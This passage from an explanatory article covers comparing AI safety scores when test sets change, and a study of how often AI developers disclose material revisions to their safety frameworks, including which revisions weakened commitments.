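| Model | 11 existing tests | All 13 tests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
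| October 2025 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Only comparisons within a column are fair. The improvement is about 0.05 on the old tests and 0.13 on the full set. A company that compared the August average on 11 tests with the October average on 13 would get 0.07, which is not the improvement on either set. If the new model had done poorly on the added tests, the same mistake could have made a real improvement look like a decline.

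OpenAI marked the two retrospective scores in its table, which is good practice. It also warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones as its taxonomies change. A developer that can no longer run an old model can relabel its saved answers under the new rules. This works for single prompts but less well for long conversations, where the user's next message depends on the last answer. The developer should also use the same AI grader for the old and new models.

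### Changes that developers don't announce

Readers can adjust for a new rule only if they know about it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers identify such changes in their safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Those frameworks address catastrophic risks, so the results don't directly apply to taxonomies of harmful content.

Zhu collected every available public version of the frameworks from the 12 developers that published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. He traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. For each material change, he then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

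Eight of the revisions came with an account, and these contained 392 material changes.

| How the developer's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's strict measure of silence combines the last two rows, giving 64%. His lenient measure uses only the last row, giving 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and gave no account of them.

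Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. On the strict measure, developers were silent about 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI made a commitment to outside research and government access optional, and left this out of its 12-item list of changes. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the people who write such lists may remember best what they added.

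The finding that many changes go unannounced is better supported than the exact percentages. Counting each section of a framework as one unit lowers the strict figure from 64% to 49%. Zhu was the only human coder, and his work was checked by Claude models, whose developer is one of the companies assessed. The models' labels often differed from his on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but the models also classified most changes as weakening commitments. It isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high, because there is no comparable study of standards in other industries.

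California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, and the EU's code of practice requires a record of how and why it changed. Zhu argues that companies should also have to list each change and its direction. A marked-up copy would meet that requirement. Zhu traced only one marked-up revision, from Anthropic. The markings showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left out two by the strict measure. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of its largest revision, which had 86 material changes.

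Content taxonomies are harder to check when a developer publishes category counts without definitions, as Apple does. A company with good reason to keep some definitions private could still publish a useful record of changes. An entry such as "We clarified our hate policy" would give a customer almost no information. A better entry, with invented details, might read: "Added immigration status to the protected characteristics (stricter). Allowed bigoted characters in fiction (looser). Relabelled 1,900 examples. Under the new rules, the previous model's violation rate is 2.6% instead of 2.1%."
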